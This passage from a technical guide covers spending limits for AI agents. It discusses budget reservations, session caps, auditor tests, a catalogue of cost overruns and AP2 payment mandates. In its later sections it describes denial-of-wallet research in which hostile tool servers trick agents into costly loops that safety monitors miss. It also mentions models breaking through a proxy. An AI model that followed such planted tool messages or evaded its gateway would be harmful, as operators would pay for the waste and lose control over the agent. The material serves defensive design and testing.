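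| Type of token | Price per million | Assumed before the call | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $4 | 0 | 300 |
| Input read from the cache | $2 | 0 | 400 |
| Input written to the cache | $8 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Output | $20 | 250 | 200 |
| **Cost** | | **$0.0146** | **$0.0100** |

The first reply leaves $0.01 in the budget. The agent then tries to write a second version, which could again cost $0.0146. That would bring the total to $0.0246, so the controller refuses the call before sending it.

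The refusal may have been unnecessary, because a second reply that cost the same as the first would have used up the budget exactly. A shorter response limit would hardly have helped, since the input alone requires a reservation of $0.0096, which leaves enough for only 20 output tokens. The reservation is this large because cache writes are expensive. On a model that does not charge for them separately, the call would need a reservation of only $0.0098 and could go ahead. An operator who uses reservations therefore has to set the budget somewhat above the expected cost, or the last call of an ordinary task may fail.

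### What a long loop costs

The ticket needs only one or two calls, but an agent that uses tools may need dozens, each with a longer history than the last. If the first prompt has s tokens and each turn adds g more, the formula already used for the refund agent's overnight loop gives the number of input tokens that n turns bill:

n·s + g·n(n − 1)/2

Each turn of that loop added only 500 tokens, because a failed refund returns little text. An agent that reads web pages or program files adds more per turn. With s = 5,000 and g = 2,000, ten turns use 140,000 billed input tokens and a hundred turns use 10.4 million, 74 times as many.

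Caching lowers the price of most of these tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million ordinary input tokens for its GPT-6 Sol model, $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache and $2.50 per million written to it. The table applies these prices to the two loops, leaving out the cost of output tokens and the higher rates for very long prompts.

| Turns | No caching | Each turn reuses all earlier tokens | Each turn writes everything and reuses nothing |
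|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.28 | $0.08 | $0.35 |
| 100 | $20.80 | $2.55 | $26.00 |

With perfect reuse, a hundred turns cost about an eighth of the full price, but still more than 30 times as much as ten turns. Some models have larger discounts. Cached input costs a twentieth of the ordinary price on several newer OpenAI models and a fortieth on some Anthropic models. These discounts shrink the part of the bill that grows with the square of the number of turns, but they don't remove it.

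An operator cannot count on the discount either. The provider can reuse a saved computation only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical. OpenAI advises developers to keep content that changes, such as timestamps, out of the beginning, and warns that summarising old messages can also prevent reuse. A prompt that opens with the current time could produce the costs in the last column, where caching makes the loop more expensive. The controller's assumption about input prices covers this case.

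### Budgets that check only past spending

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to the models of many providers. It can set a budget for a session, the set of calls that share an identifier. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the gateway adds the cost of each successful call to the session's total after the response arrives. Before the next call, it compares that total with the budget but doesn't consider what the call might cost. A session can therefore exceed its budget, as in LiteLLM's sample error message, where a session with a $5 budget has spent $5.0032.

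The excess is small when an agent makes one call at a time. But if k calls are in progress at once and each can cost up to c, the total can pass the budget by up to k·c. Suppose 20 sub-agents share a $5 budget and the recorded total is just under $5. If each sub-agent then starts a $0.50 call before any of the others is recorded, the gateway admits all 20, and the session can cost almost $15. The operator can reduce the excess by limiting the number of simultaneous calls and the cost of each one.

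Other products also allow this kind of excess and document it. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a limit for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. A session with a 50-cent budget can stop at 53 cents, and the excess can reach the cost of one model request for each parallel thread. Docker's *Budget* explains that Docker's own agent tool checks its limits between turns, and the page recommends leaving some headroom. One advantage of these designs over reservation is that they never refuse a call that the budget could have covered.

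LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* says that the gateway also reserves a request's estimated maximum cost by default, against "the applicable budget". The document does not specify whether that includes session budgets, and the separate guide to session budgets mentions only past spending. An operator who relies on a session budget should therefore test it with parallel calls.

Whichever method a gateway uses, it needs a reliable record of past spending. If LiteLLM runs without a database, it logs one warning at startup and then continues to serve requests even after they exceed its overall budget. When LiteLLM runs on several servers, it keeps the running totals in a shared store, and if that store restarts from an old copy, the recorded spending can be too low. An optional setting makes LiteLLM compare the totals with its database and refuse requests when it can't verify spending against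 either the store or the database.

### What an hourly reset does to a long loop

LiteLLM's session counters expire after an hour by default, though an operator can change this. LiteLLM does not state whether the hour starts with the session's first call or restarts with every call, and the difference matters a great deal for a slow loop.

If the hour starts with the first call, a $5 session budget allows $5 an hour, so a loop that runs from ten in the evening until six in the morning could spend $40. A cap on the number of calls has the same weakness. The refund agent made 200 calls in those eight hours, or about 25 an hour, which is the cap in LiteLLM's example. The counter might reset each time just before the cap took effect.

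If every call restarts the hour, LiteLLM would stop that loop after 25 calls. A task could still get a new budget by pausing for more than an hour, for instance while it waits for a person's approval. In both cases, the operator can avoid the problem by making the counters last longer than the longest task.

The caller supplies the session identifier. LiteLLM can refuse calls without one, but a program that generated a new identifier for each call would get a new budget each time. The platform should therefore choose the identifier once per task and prevent the agent from changing it.

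### When a budget cap acts too late

Microsoft makes a broader objection to budget caps in an article about TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling agents' costs. It argues that a cap cannot stop a runaway task because the total is known only after the money has been spent. The article discusses monthly caps on a team or an API key, the credential that identifies a customer's program to the provider.

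The objection holds for caps that depend on billing data. OpenAI warns that its project-wide spending limits may not take effect immediately, that its alerts do not stop requests, and that its cost reports show only daily totals. A task could overspend and finish before any of these stopped or reported it. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* ranks companies on five levels, the lowest for those that discover overruns through monthly bills.

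A monthly cap can prevent overspending if a gateway reserves money before each call and refuses any call that would break the limit. But one runaway task can still use up the whole month's money, and every other task that uses the same key then fails. A session budget that checks past spending avoids this problem because it covers only one task, but calls already in progress can push spending past the limit before it acts. OpenAI's controller limits a single task and acts before each call.

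TokenOps itself includes such a check. Before a call, it compares the most the call could cost with the money left for the task, and shortens the response or stops the task if necessary. But by default, each process reads its own copy of the total and updates the shared record only after the call, so processes with outdated copies could together approve more spending than the limit allows. A stricter mode reads the shared record before every call, which adds a network round trip.

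Microsoft learned how much the shared record matters from a bug in its own tests. A research agent and a summarising agent worked on one task in separate processes, and each counted only its own spending. The two agents could therefore together spend up to $4 under a joint limit of $2, without either count exceeding the limit. The developers fixed this by moving the count into one record that both agents use.

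Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a task from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of tasks that finished within the limit from 18 to 26. The trials compared TokenOps with having no controls, so they do not show how much the check before each call contributed. TokenOps can also switch to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget, which may explain much of the saving. The figures also do not measure whether the finished tasks were correct.

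### Combining several limits

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, each task and each day. It also recommends that a component outside the agent's loop check these budgets before each call, so that text in the prompt cannot lead the agent to bypass them. AWS reports no tests of this arrangement, but the reasoning is sound, because each kind of limit misses something that another catches.

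| Limit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | A response that goes on too long | Long prompts and repeated calls |
| Run budget | Costly calls and long loops within a task | Large numbers of separate tasks, and charges outside its count |
| Iteration cap | Loops of cheap calls, even when prices are unknown | A few very expensive calls |
| Retry limit | Software that keeps resending a failed request | A model that keeps asking for the same tool |
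| Time limit | Tasks that hang or run all night | Fast spending, especially by parallel agents |
| Daily cap | Many tasks that each stay within budget | One task that uses up the day's money |

AWS says the limit per cycle catches runaway loops. If a cycle means one pass through the loop, the limit catches only loops in which a single pass is expensive. No pass in the refund agent's overnight loop cost more than 31 cents.

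An iteration cap would have stopped that loop. Later turns cost more than earlier ones, so a cap reduces the cost by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of turns. In the example with 2,000 new tokens per turn, stopping after 25 turns instead of 100 reduces the uncached input cost from $20.80 to $1.45. But a cap is a poor substitute for a budget because, as Microsoft points out, a step count doesn't measure spending, and one step with a lot of reasoning can use thousands of tokens.

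A retry limit only controls how many times the software that sends requests can resend one that failed. In the overnight loop, the model received the error and asked for the refund again. That was a new request each time, so the retry count went back to zero. TokenOps has a separate rule for when the same action and result keep repeating. It adds a correction to the prompt, and if the repetition continues, it stops the task.

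A low limit on output can also cause failures. OpenAI bills a model's reasoning as output, so the reasoning may use up the limit before the model has written its answer. The controller records the cost of the unfinished response and then blocks the task.

AWS also recommends capping tool calls and limiting the growth of the history. A tool call can cost money twice, once for the service and again when the model reads the result. Limiting the history's growth reduces g in the loop formula. AWS also suggests slowing an agent's requests as the day's spending approaches its limit, so that a busy day does not end in a shutdown. For sessions stuck in a runaway loop, it recommends stopping them, because slowing them only postpones the cost.

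### Stopping in the middle of a task

A budget can run out partway through a task, such as after the refund agent has issued the $38 refund but before it has told the customer. If the platform then restarted the task from the beginning, the agent might pay the refund twice.

Anthropic's hosted sessions pause when they reach the budget. They keep their history, still accept the results of tool calls that have already begun, and continue from where they stopped if the operator raises the budget. Docker's tool instead ends the run and reports which limit the run reached. Its logs also show whether a run exhausted its budget or finished normally, so an operator can find the half-completed refunds and check them against the payment ledger.

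### Tests for a spending limit

An auditor can test most of these limits without paying for a model. OpenAI's example includes a stand-in that returns a fixed reply with fixed token counts and counts the calls it receives. The auditor can run a similar stand-in as a separate server in place of the provider, so that the server's log records spending independently of the controller. As in the network tests, the auditor should first confirm that a permitted call succeeds, here one well within the budget.

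**Parallel calls.** The auditor sets a budget that covers only one call, delays the server's replies, and sends ten calls at once. With the figures from ticket #4821, a controller that reserves money before each call should let only one through. A controller that checks only past spending would let all ten through, at a total cost of $0.10 against a budget of $0.02. The auditor should repeat the test from several processes, since the lock in OpenAI's code works only within a single process. For tasks that run across several processes, OpenAI recommends a shared store that checks the budget and reserves the money in one operation.

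In the retry test, the server waits until the client has given up, then finishes the response and records its cost. The auditor compares the number of requests in the server's log with the controller's count. OpenAI's controller should keep the money reserved and block the task. LiteLLM adds only successful calls to a session's total, so the total might omit a call that failed for the client but still cost money.

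**Sub-agents.** The main agent starts two others in separate processes, and all three try to spend the full budget. Their combined cost should stay within that budget. If each process counted only its own spending, as in Microsoft's bug, the total would come close to three times the limit. Docker avoids this problem by making all the agents in a run share one budget, so that a run can't raise its limit by starting more agents.

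To test restarts, the auditor stops a task after it has spent half its budget, resumes it, and checks how much more it can spend. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, spending restored from an earlier session does not count against the new call's budget, and Anthropic notes that clearing the conversation resets the budget. OpenAI's sample code keeps its totals only in memory, so they are lost if the program stops. A platform that automatically restarts failed tasks could therefore give each attempt a full budget. For LiteLLM, the auditor should also keep a session running for more than an hour, once with regular calls and once with a long pause.

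**Paid tools.** This test needs real tools and a little real money. The auditor runs a task that uses every paid tool the agent has and compares the controller's total with the provider's bill. OpenAI charges a cent for each web search, plus the tokens in the results. That is as much as the first reply to ticket #4821 cost, but the controller does not count it. Anthropic's hosted sessions count web searches and running time. Neither would include another company's charges, such as those for the refund agent's image service.

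Models without a known price need a similar check. Docker's tool warns the user but counts the cost of these models as zero, whereas Anthropic refuses to start a session with a budget if any model in the session has no public price. LiteLLM cannot reserve money for some image and audio requests, and it can determine the full cost of a batch of requests in a file only when the batch finishes.

The auditor also has to allow for delays in recording. Apache APISIX, another gateway, updates its usage counter only after a response has finished, and the project advises testers to wait for the update before sending the next request. Otherwise a working limit may appear to have failed. The parallel test should not include this wait, because real agents do not wait for the counter to update.

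## Recorded budget overruns and experiments that force costly loops

Some operators have paid for tasks that no spending limit stopped. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of these overruns from public software projects. Other researchers have built hostile tools that cause overruns, to measure how much an attacker could make an operator pay.

### Where the reports came from

Khan started with agent software on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars. He kept 21 projects that either offered a budget or token limit or had an issue about runaway spending, and searched their issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He accepted an issue if it reported lost money or an inflated token count, described a specific fault, or showed a maintainer acknowledging the problem. This produced 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026.

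Khan counts 63 of the 110 cases as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. The rest are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

A second person labelled the entries independently, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). However, the categories they used were different from the grouping behind the figure of 63. They included "fixed bug" and "unfixed bug", and 82 of the 110 entries have one of those two labels. Khan notes that no single filter on the published data reproduces the 63, so it depends on his own grouping.

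### Causes and costs

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, without separate counts for the 63.

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent or its software keeps repeating a step | 27 |
| Cost records are missing or wrong | 22 |
| The prompt keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data inflates the cost | 13 |
| The software has no working budget feature | 12 |
| Sub-agents multiply the spending | 11 |
| The software silently drops a setting meant for the provider | 6 |
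| Images and other media inflate the prompt | 6 |

These counts are rough. The two raters agreed only moderately on causes (kappa = 0.44), partly because one incident can have several. They agreed well only on faulty cost records and media.

One user of Danswer, an assistant for searching company documents, reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which makes up most of the money in the catalogue. At the other extreme, a LangGraph agent that Khan reproduced for his experiments spent about half a cent on eight calls. It still belongs in the catalogue because the loop had no limit on its cost.

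A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in compaction, the step that summarises old messages when a conversation gets too long. A run budget or an iteration cap could have stopped the loop. The developers fixed the bug two days after it was reported. Khan lists one other Claude Code issue of the same kind, and its log refers to at least ten more from August to December 2025.

Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, used an extra model call to observe the agent's work. Because of a fault, one of these calls could reach 2 million tokens during runs with many tool calls, which would cost $4 at $2 per million tokens. An iteration cap would not have helped, and only a limit that estimates a call's cost in advance would have stopped it.

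### Overruns that nobody reported

The catalogue includes an overrun only if somebody noticed it and described it publicly, in English, on the page of a popular open-source project. Companies that sell closed products keep such reports in their own systems, and a large customer may not notice a few hundred dollars on its bill. The 22 entries about faulty cost records suggest that some users could not have noticed their overruns.

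Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. But a collection of complaints would rarely include such a case, because users have no reason to complain when a limit works.

Khan then checked whether his keywords had produced the pattern by examining 20 other popular projects, chosen without first searching for budget problems. He retrieved 3,461 issues, read 186 and found qualifying reports in 12 of the projects, so overruns are not limited to the first 21 projects. Neither sample gives a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the projects' users ran.

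### A budget that code cannot spend twice

Khan's remedy uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. After one part hands a value to another, the compiler rejects any code in the first part that still uses it. Khan wrote a library that treats a budget as such a value. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new, smaller one. Dividing it among sub-agents uses up the original and returns separate parts. The compiler therefore rejects a program that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after dividing it.

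The compiler cannot determine what a model call will cost, so money is reserved before each call while the program runs, as in OpenAI's controller. The compiler only prevents programmers from mishandling the reservation, for example by letting two sub-agents spend the same money.

Khan tested this with three sub-agents that started at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and the programs reserved 31 units per call. Khan ran each version 30 times.

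| Program | Budget | Calls completed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Python with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust with the budget divided in three | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust with the budget divided in three | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Only the program without a lock overspent, and it did so every time. Khan tried three ways of writing the same mistake in Rust, and the compiler rejected all three. But the lock prevented overspending just as well, and the program that used it completed a call, while the Rust program, which divided the budget, completed none. Each Rust sub-agent had 20 units and needed to reserve 31, so all three stopped, although their combined 60 units would have covered two calls.

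### Which overruns the remedy would have stopped

According to Khan, none of the 21 projects is written in Rust, so the compiler would have stopped none of the 63 overruns. He estimates that if the developers had used Rust and his library, it could have prevented at most about 12 of the 110 entries, those where the software had no working budget feature. He does not say how many of the 12 are among the 63.

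That estimate may be slightly low, since his experiment suggests that the compiler would also catch some of the 11 cases involving sub-agents. But developers who never thought of adding a budget would not have installed a library for one, and those who did think of it could have used a lock in Python. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that reserved the same amounts also never overspent.

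The reservation would have helped much more often, because it limits the cost of a loop whatever caused it. In another test, Khan gave a repeating agent a budget of two cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which limited only the number of steps, overspent in all 30 runs. So did two tools that checked the cost after each call. Khan's library never overspent. The model's settings made the 30 runs nearly identical, so they count as little more than one observation per tool.

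By default, Khan's library reserves four to six times what a call ends up costing, so it can refuse work while most of the budget is unspent. It also relies on the provider's report of how many tokens each call used. Khan simulated 1,000 tasks with a provider that reported only half the true usage, and 666 of them exceeded the budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, all of them exceeded it, by 138% on average. Comparing the records with the real bill after every third call reduced the average overrun to 23%.

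### A hostile tool that still does its job

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider makes a victim's system use services that the victim pays for. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), includes attacks that use chains of tool calls to keep a model running. An attacker might do this to harm a competitor or to exhaust a budget so that real tasks fail.

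In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls one tool server the agent already uses, but not the model, the agent platform or the user's request. The server eventually returns the correct result, but its messages first present the job as a procedure with several stages, each of which requires the model to write a lot of useless text. An automated search refined the wording of these messages.

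The researchers tested six models on 464 requests from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, using a simulated agent. Average output per request rose to between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens, and exceeded 60,000 in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations.

The largest increase was 658 times, for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the model normally wrote 87 tokens but wrote 57,255 under attack. The ratio counts only output tokens, though the paper calls it an increase in cost, and it is so high partly because the normal answers were short. Seed-32B wrote more under attack, 90,298 tokens, but that was only 95 times its usual output. At $20 per million output tokens, the price in OpenAI's support-ticket example, Mistral Large's output would cost $1.15 under attack instead of less than a fifth of a cent.

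The attack succeeded and the agent still completed the task in 76% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Without an attack, the agents completed 84% to 100%. A state check would pass most of the attacked tasks, because the agents did the work correctly but spent too much on it.

A limit on each response does not stop the attack, because the total output still grows with the number of responses. The researchers capped every response at 16,384 tokens, but the attack used about six tool calls, which could together produce 98,304 tokens without any response exceeding the cap.

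Limits on the whole session worked better, but they only reduced the loss. When Zhou and colleagues capped the total tokens or tool calls, the hostile server adapted and used up whatever the cap allowed. If an operator gives each task a $1 budget and 1,000 tasks a day use the hostile tool, the attacker can still waste nearly $1,000 a day. The operator also needs a daily cap, and needs to investigate when ordinary tasks start reaching their budgets.

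Monitors that look for harmful content missed nearly all of the attacks. Two safety models that read the full record of each task each flagged less than 3% of them, as did a prompt asking the model to watch for suspicious behaviour. The attack also affected other users of the same hardware, slowing an unrelated workload to about half its normal speed.

### Loops made from simple tools

An attacker can create costly loops without an automated search. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 simple tools they had written to an agent's ordinary ones. Some prompted the model to repeat text, some added side tasks, and others led it through several stages of checking and then back to the first. Each call looked reasonable, but together the calls formed a loop.

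The researchers added these tools to the 44 that the coding agent Qwen Code already had, and gave it seven programming problems. Average token use per problem rose 5.5 times with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 142 times with MiniMax-M2, from 45,900 to 6.5 million. GLM-4.6 used the most, 33.8 million. Some runs reached their limits without finishing or producing anything. The limits were high, at 1,000 turns per session and 20 tool calls per turn, so a lower iteration cap would have reduced the largest figures.

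With a general-purpose agent, the increase was at most 14.6 times. The agent's accuracy on science questions hardly changed for most models, but its accuracy on a coding test fell below 10% for three models. A tool that makes the agent fail is easier to notice than the one Zhou and colleagues built.

Lee and colleagues also tried a setting that suppresses words models tend to use when they begin second thoughts. Token use still rose by up to 15.4 times, because the loop adds calls instead of making each one longer. They recommend that defences examine the pattern of tool calls. Microsoft's TokenOps does a simple version of this with a rule that reacts when the same action and result keep repeating, but the rule might miss a loop that passes through several tools.

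### Tool results that the operator pays for repeatedly

Oversized tool results that stay in the conversation raise the number of tokens each turn adds, which is g in the loop-cost formula. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Persistent Billable State*, using 243 runs with models from six families.

In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Dollar costs are more informative than this ratio, because any long task has a total input far larger than its first prompt. Of 69 attacked sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.40, which is 136 times the $0.025 cost of the most expensive harmless session.

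The three studies' largest ratios measure different things and cannot be ranked against each other.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per request | The same model with an honest server | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output tokens per problem | The same agent without the hostile tools | 142 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens per session | The first call of the same session | 14,293 |

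Zhang and colleagues measured how much old tool results add to costs by repeating tasks with two providers under different rules for the conversation history. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%, after discounts for cached input. Deleting old results saved money, but only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on them succeeded with each provider. When fixed rules compressed the results instead, 10 of the 12 succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other.

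The researchers then built a defence that acts before a tool result goes back to the model. It limits the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of further calls and the total cost. In replays of recorded sessions, the defence contained all 41 recurring attacks under each of three groups of settings, but a replay cannot show how an attacker would adapt to the limits.

In a test of the spending limit on 24 workflows, 13 succeeded with a fixed cap of $0.10. When the limit allowed more spending as a task progressed, 22 succeeded and none stopped early. So a fixed cap low enough to limit the cost of attacks can also interrupt many ordinary tasks.

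Few developers seem to have added such limits. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software and found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in only 71. But the limits belong in the agent platform, which controls what is sent to the model, so this scan is weak evidence of how many platforms have them.

### A separate budget for each step

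*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task's budget among its steps to try to limit attacks without stopping ordinary work. Before the agent starts, a trusted program called the host loads a fixed plan. The refund agent's plan might be to find the order, assess the photograph, issue the refund and write to the customer. The model decides how to carry out each step but cannot add steps to the plan.

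A step becomes available only after the host has confirmed in the shop's own records that the earlier ones are complete. A statement to that effect by the agent or a tool does not count. Between steps, the host replaces the conversation with a short summary assembled by fixed rules, so an oversized result from the image service would not add to the cost of later steps.

Each step's budget has to cover reservations as well as actual use. Suppose a step makes three calls that use 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and each could have used 3,000 more. The step uses 12,000 tokens in total, but it needs a budget of 15,000 because it has used 7,000 before the last call and must reserve 8,000 for that call.

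The host uses harmless runs to estimate how much budget a step needs. It takes the most demanding step of each training task, chooses a value near the top of that range, and adds a margin. Every step that calls a model gets a budget based on this estimate, or on its first request if that is larger. A step such as writing the message to the customer might therefore get as much as the hardest step, and an attacker could waste the surplus. But each step gets its budget only once, even if the agent restarts or changes its approach.

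A gateway enforces the budgets. Every model and tool call passes through the gateway, which reserves tokens for each model call much as OpenAI's controller reserves money. It checks each result before releasing it to the agent. It also limits the number and length of calls and the size of tool results, and it stops a step that keeps repeating without progress.

### One allowance for recovery

If a step uses up its budget or the gateway stops it, the host may try to recover it using a separate allowance that all the steps share. With a task limit of 100,000 tokens and 10% set aside for recovery, ordinary work could use 90,000 tokens and all recovery attempts together could use 10,000. If the image service kept returning errors until the photograph step used up its budget, the host could use some of the 10,000 for another attempt.

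Nothing refills this allowance, and the number of attempts is also limited for the whole task. Without these rules, an attacker could get more money by causing a failure whenever it ran low. An early attack can still use up the allowance, and a harmless failure later would then end the task.

Before each attempt, the host checks what the interrupted step has already done. If the payment service has issued the $38 refund, the host keeps that result and does not request another refund. If the host cannot tell whether the refund went through, it does not retry.

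### What ordinary tasks lose and what the bound requires

Chen and colleagues tested the design on ordinary workflows and on attacks. They report that it limited total token use, reduced the effect of the attacks and preserved the agents' success at ordinary tasks.

The design still has drawbacks for ordinary work. A task that never fails cannot use the tokens set aside for recovery. The host does not start a step whose calculated budget exceeds what remains, even if the step would have used much less. A legitimate step is interrupted if it needs more than the training runs did, and the researchers do not guarantee that recovery will succeed. Somebody also has to write a plan and a check for every step in advance, which is practical for refunds but much harder for open-ended research.

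Arithmetic guarantees that total use stays within the limit, provided that no call uses more than the gateway reserved for it. This requires the provider to count tokens as the gateway does, enforce the output limit and report usage correctly. If a report shows that a call exceeded its reservation, the gateway ends the task, and the guarantee no longer applies to that task. The gateway would not detect a report that is too low, and Khan's simulation shows how quickly underreported usage can exceed a budget.

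The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot alter the host, the gateway or the records used to check each step, and that the agent has no credentials for contacting a model directly. The gateway is software and may have flaws, as did the proxy that OpenAI's models broke through in July 2026.

Like other budgets for a single task, this one does not stop an attacker from opening a thousand refund requests. It also leaves out the fees the image service charges.

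## Limits on payments an agent makes: the Agent Payments Protocol

A run budget for model calls does not limit the money an agent sends to other people. If the refund agent left out a decimal point and refunded $3,800 instead of $38.00, the mistake would take one tool call and about as many tokens as the correct refund, and the customer might not return the extra money.

How much a payer can recover depends on the payment method. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that US law presumes a consumer authorised an electronic transfer if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. A credit card holder can still dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. A wire transfer generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

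In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for authorising and recording payments by agents. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further.

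### Who signs a mandate and who checks it

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. The signature identifies the key that made it and reveals any later change to the record. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase.

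| Mandate | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | The user | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The merchant |
| Open Payment | The user | Limits on amount, total, frequency, payee and date | The credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Closed Checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent | One checkout, which the merchant has also signed | The merchant |
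| Closed Payment | The user if present, otherwise the agent | One amount, payee and payment method | The credential provider, any card network and the merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider is the company, such as a digital wallet provider, that supplies the user's payment details. Any of the mandates can have an expiry time.

The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. Ordinary code must do all the checking, even if the merchant also uses an agent. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol has these rules because its designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. In one variant, the company that provides the agent signs for the user with its own key. The merchant then has to trust that the company asked the user.

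### One purchase with a $100 ceiling

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a particular pair of shoes for no more than $100, and a shop offers them for $90. If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout listing the shoes and the price.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the checkout.
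3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the hash with the checkout it signed and asks its payment processor to take the money.
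6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

Only the user checks the $100 ceiling here. If the price were $120 and the user approved it, the payment would go through, because the mandate would authorise $120.

If the user wants the agent to wait for a lower price, the ceiling has to go into an open Payment Mandate. An open Checkout Mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. Both mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them. The user approves both mandates and then leaves.

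When the price falls to $90, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee against the user's limits, and the shop checks the goods. At $120, the credential provider would refuse the payment and return an error, even if a web page had convinced the agent that the user would pay more. The shop or the credential provider can also ask the user to approve the purchase personally.

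The Agent Payments Protocol recommends giving each mandate the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. Its sample mandates last an hour, but an agent waiting for a sale may need one that lasts weeks, and an attacker who took over the agent could use the mandate until it expired.

Developers also need to check the units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the ceiling for one payment in cents, so $100 is 10,000, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It does not specify a unit for the total budget, and its example is 1000.00. If the program that writes a budget uses cents and the program that checks it uses dollars, the limit will be a hundred times too high.

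### Why twenty payments of $90 pass a $100 limit

A $100 limit on each payment does not limit the number of payments, so an agent could still make twenty payments of $90 and spend $1,800. AP2 therefore also defines a budget, which caps the total, and a recurrence limit, which controls how often and how many times the agent may reuse a mandate. The table shows what each limit would do if an agent attempted all twenty payments in one day.

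| Limit added to the $100 ceiling | Payments that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $1,800 |
| Budget of $200 | 2 | $180 |
| One payment a week | 1 | $90 |
| Only the shoe shop as payee | 20, if all go to that shop | $1,800 |

The weekly limit only slows the loss, because the agent can spend another $90 every week until the mandate expires or reaches its maximum number of uses. The payee limit prevents payments to anyone other than the permitted shop, but it doesn't prevent repeated orders from that shop.

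The first row assumes that nobody stops the agent from reusing the mandate. Under AP2's rules, an agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but only the agent is required to prevent reuse, and the designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. They suggest having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, which would help if the agent's model could not bypass that code.

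A budget also requires someone to keep a running total of earlier payments, but AP2's description of the budget does not assign this to a single party. If two credential providers kept separate totals, the agent could spend the budget twice, much as two agents did in Microsoft's test of its cost controls.

Some software cannot yet enforce these limits. FARIGATE, which makes a gate for checking agents' requests, says in its documentation that the gate records AP2 budget and recurrence limits but does not enforce them across payments. If a user signed a $200 budget, all twenty payments could still pass this gate. An auditor can test for this by submitting three $90 payments against a $200 budget, first one after another and then all at once.

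### Limits set by a payment provider

A payment provider can apply similar limits without AP2. Dakota, for example, lets customers limit the amount and number of payments within a time window and list the permitted payees. The running totals come from usage records in the payment system, so Dakota presumably enforces the limits there rather than in the agent.

Dakota's documentation explains that without an overall ceiling, each payee has a separate budget. An agent that may pay five suppliers $100 a week each can therefore spend $500 a week, and adding a sixth supplier on the same terms raises that to $600 even though nobody has changed the limit for any supplier. Dakota requires an overall ceiling on amount or number before a customer can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Customers can always remove payees.

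Dakota also does not let customers change the length of the window on an existing mandate. Records of past payments do not include the window that applied, so a change would regroup all earlier spending. Shortening a monthly window to a day, for instance, could make most of the month's spending stop counting toward the limit.

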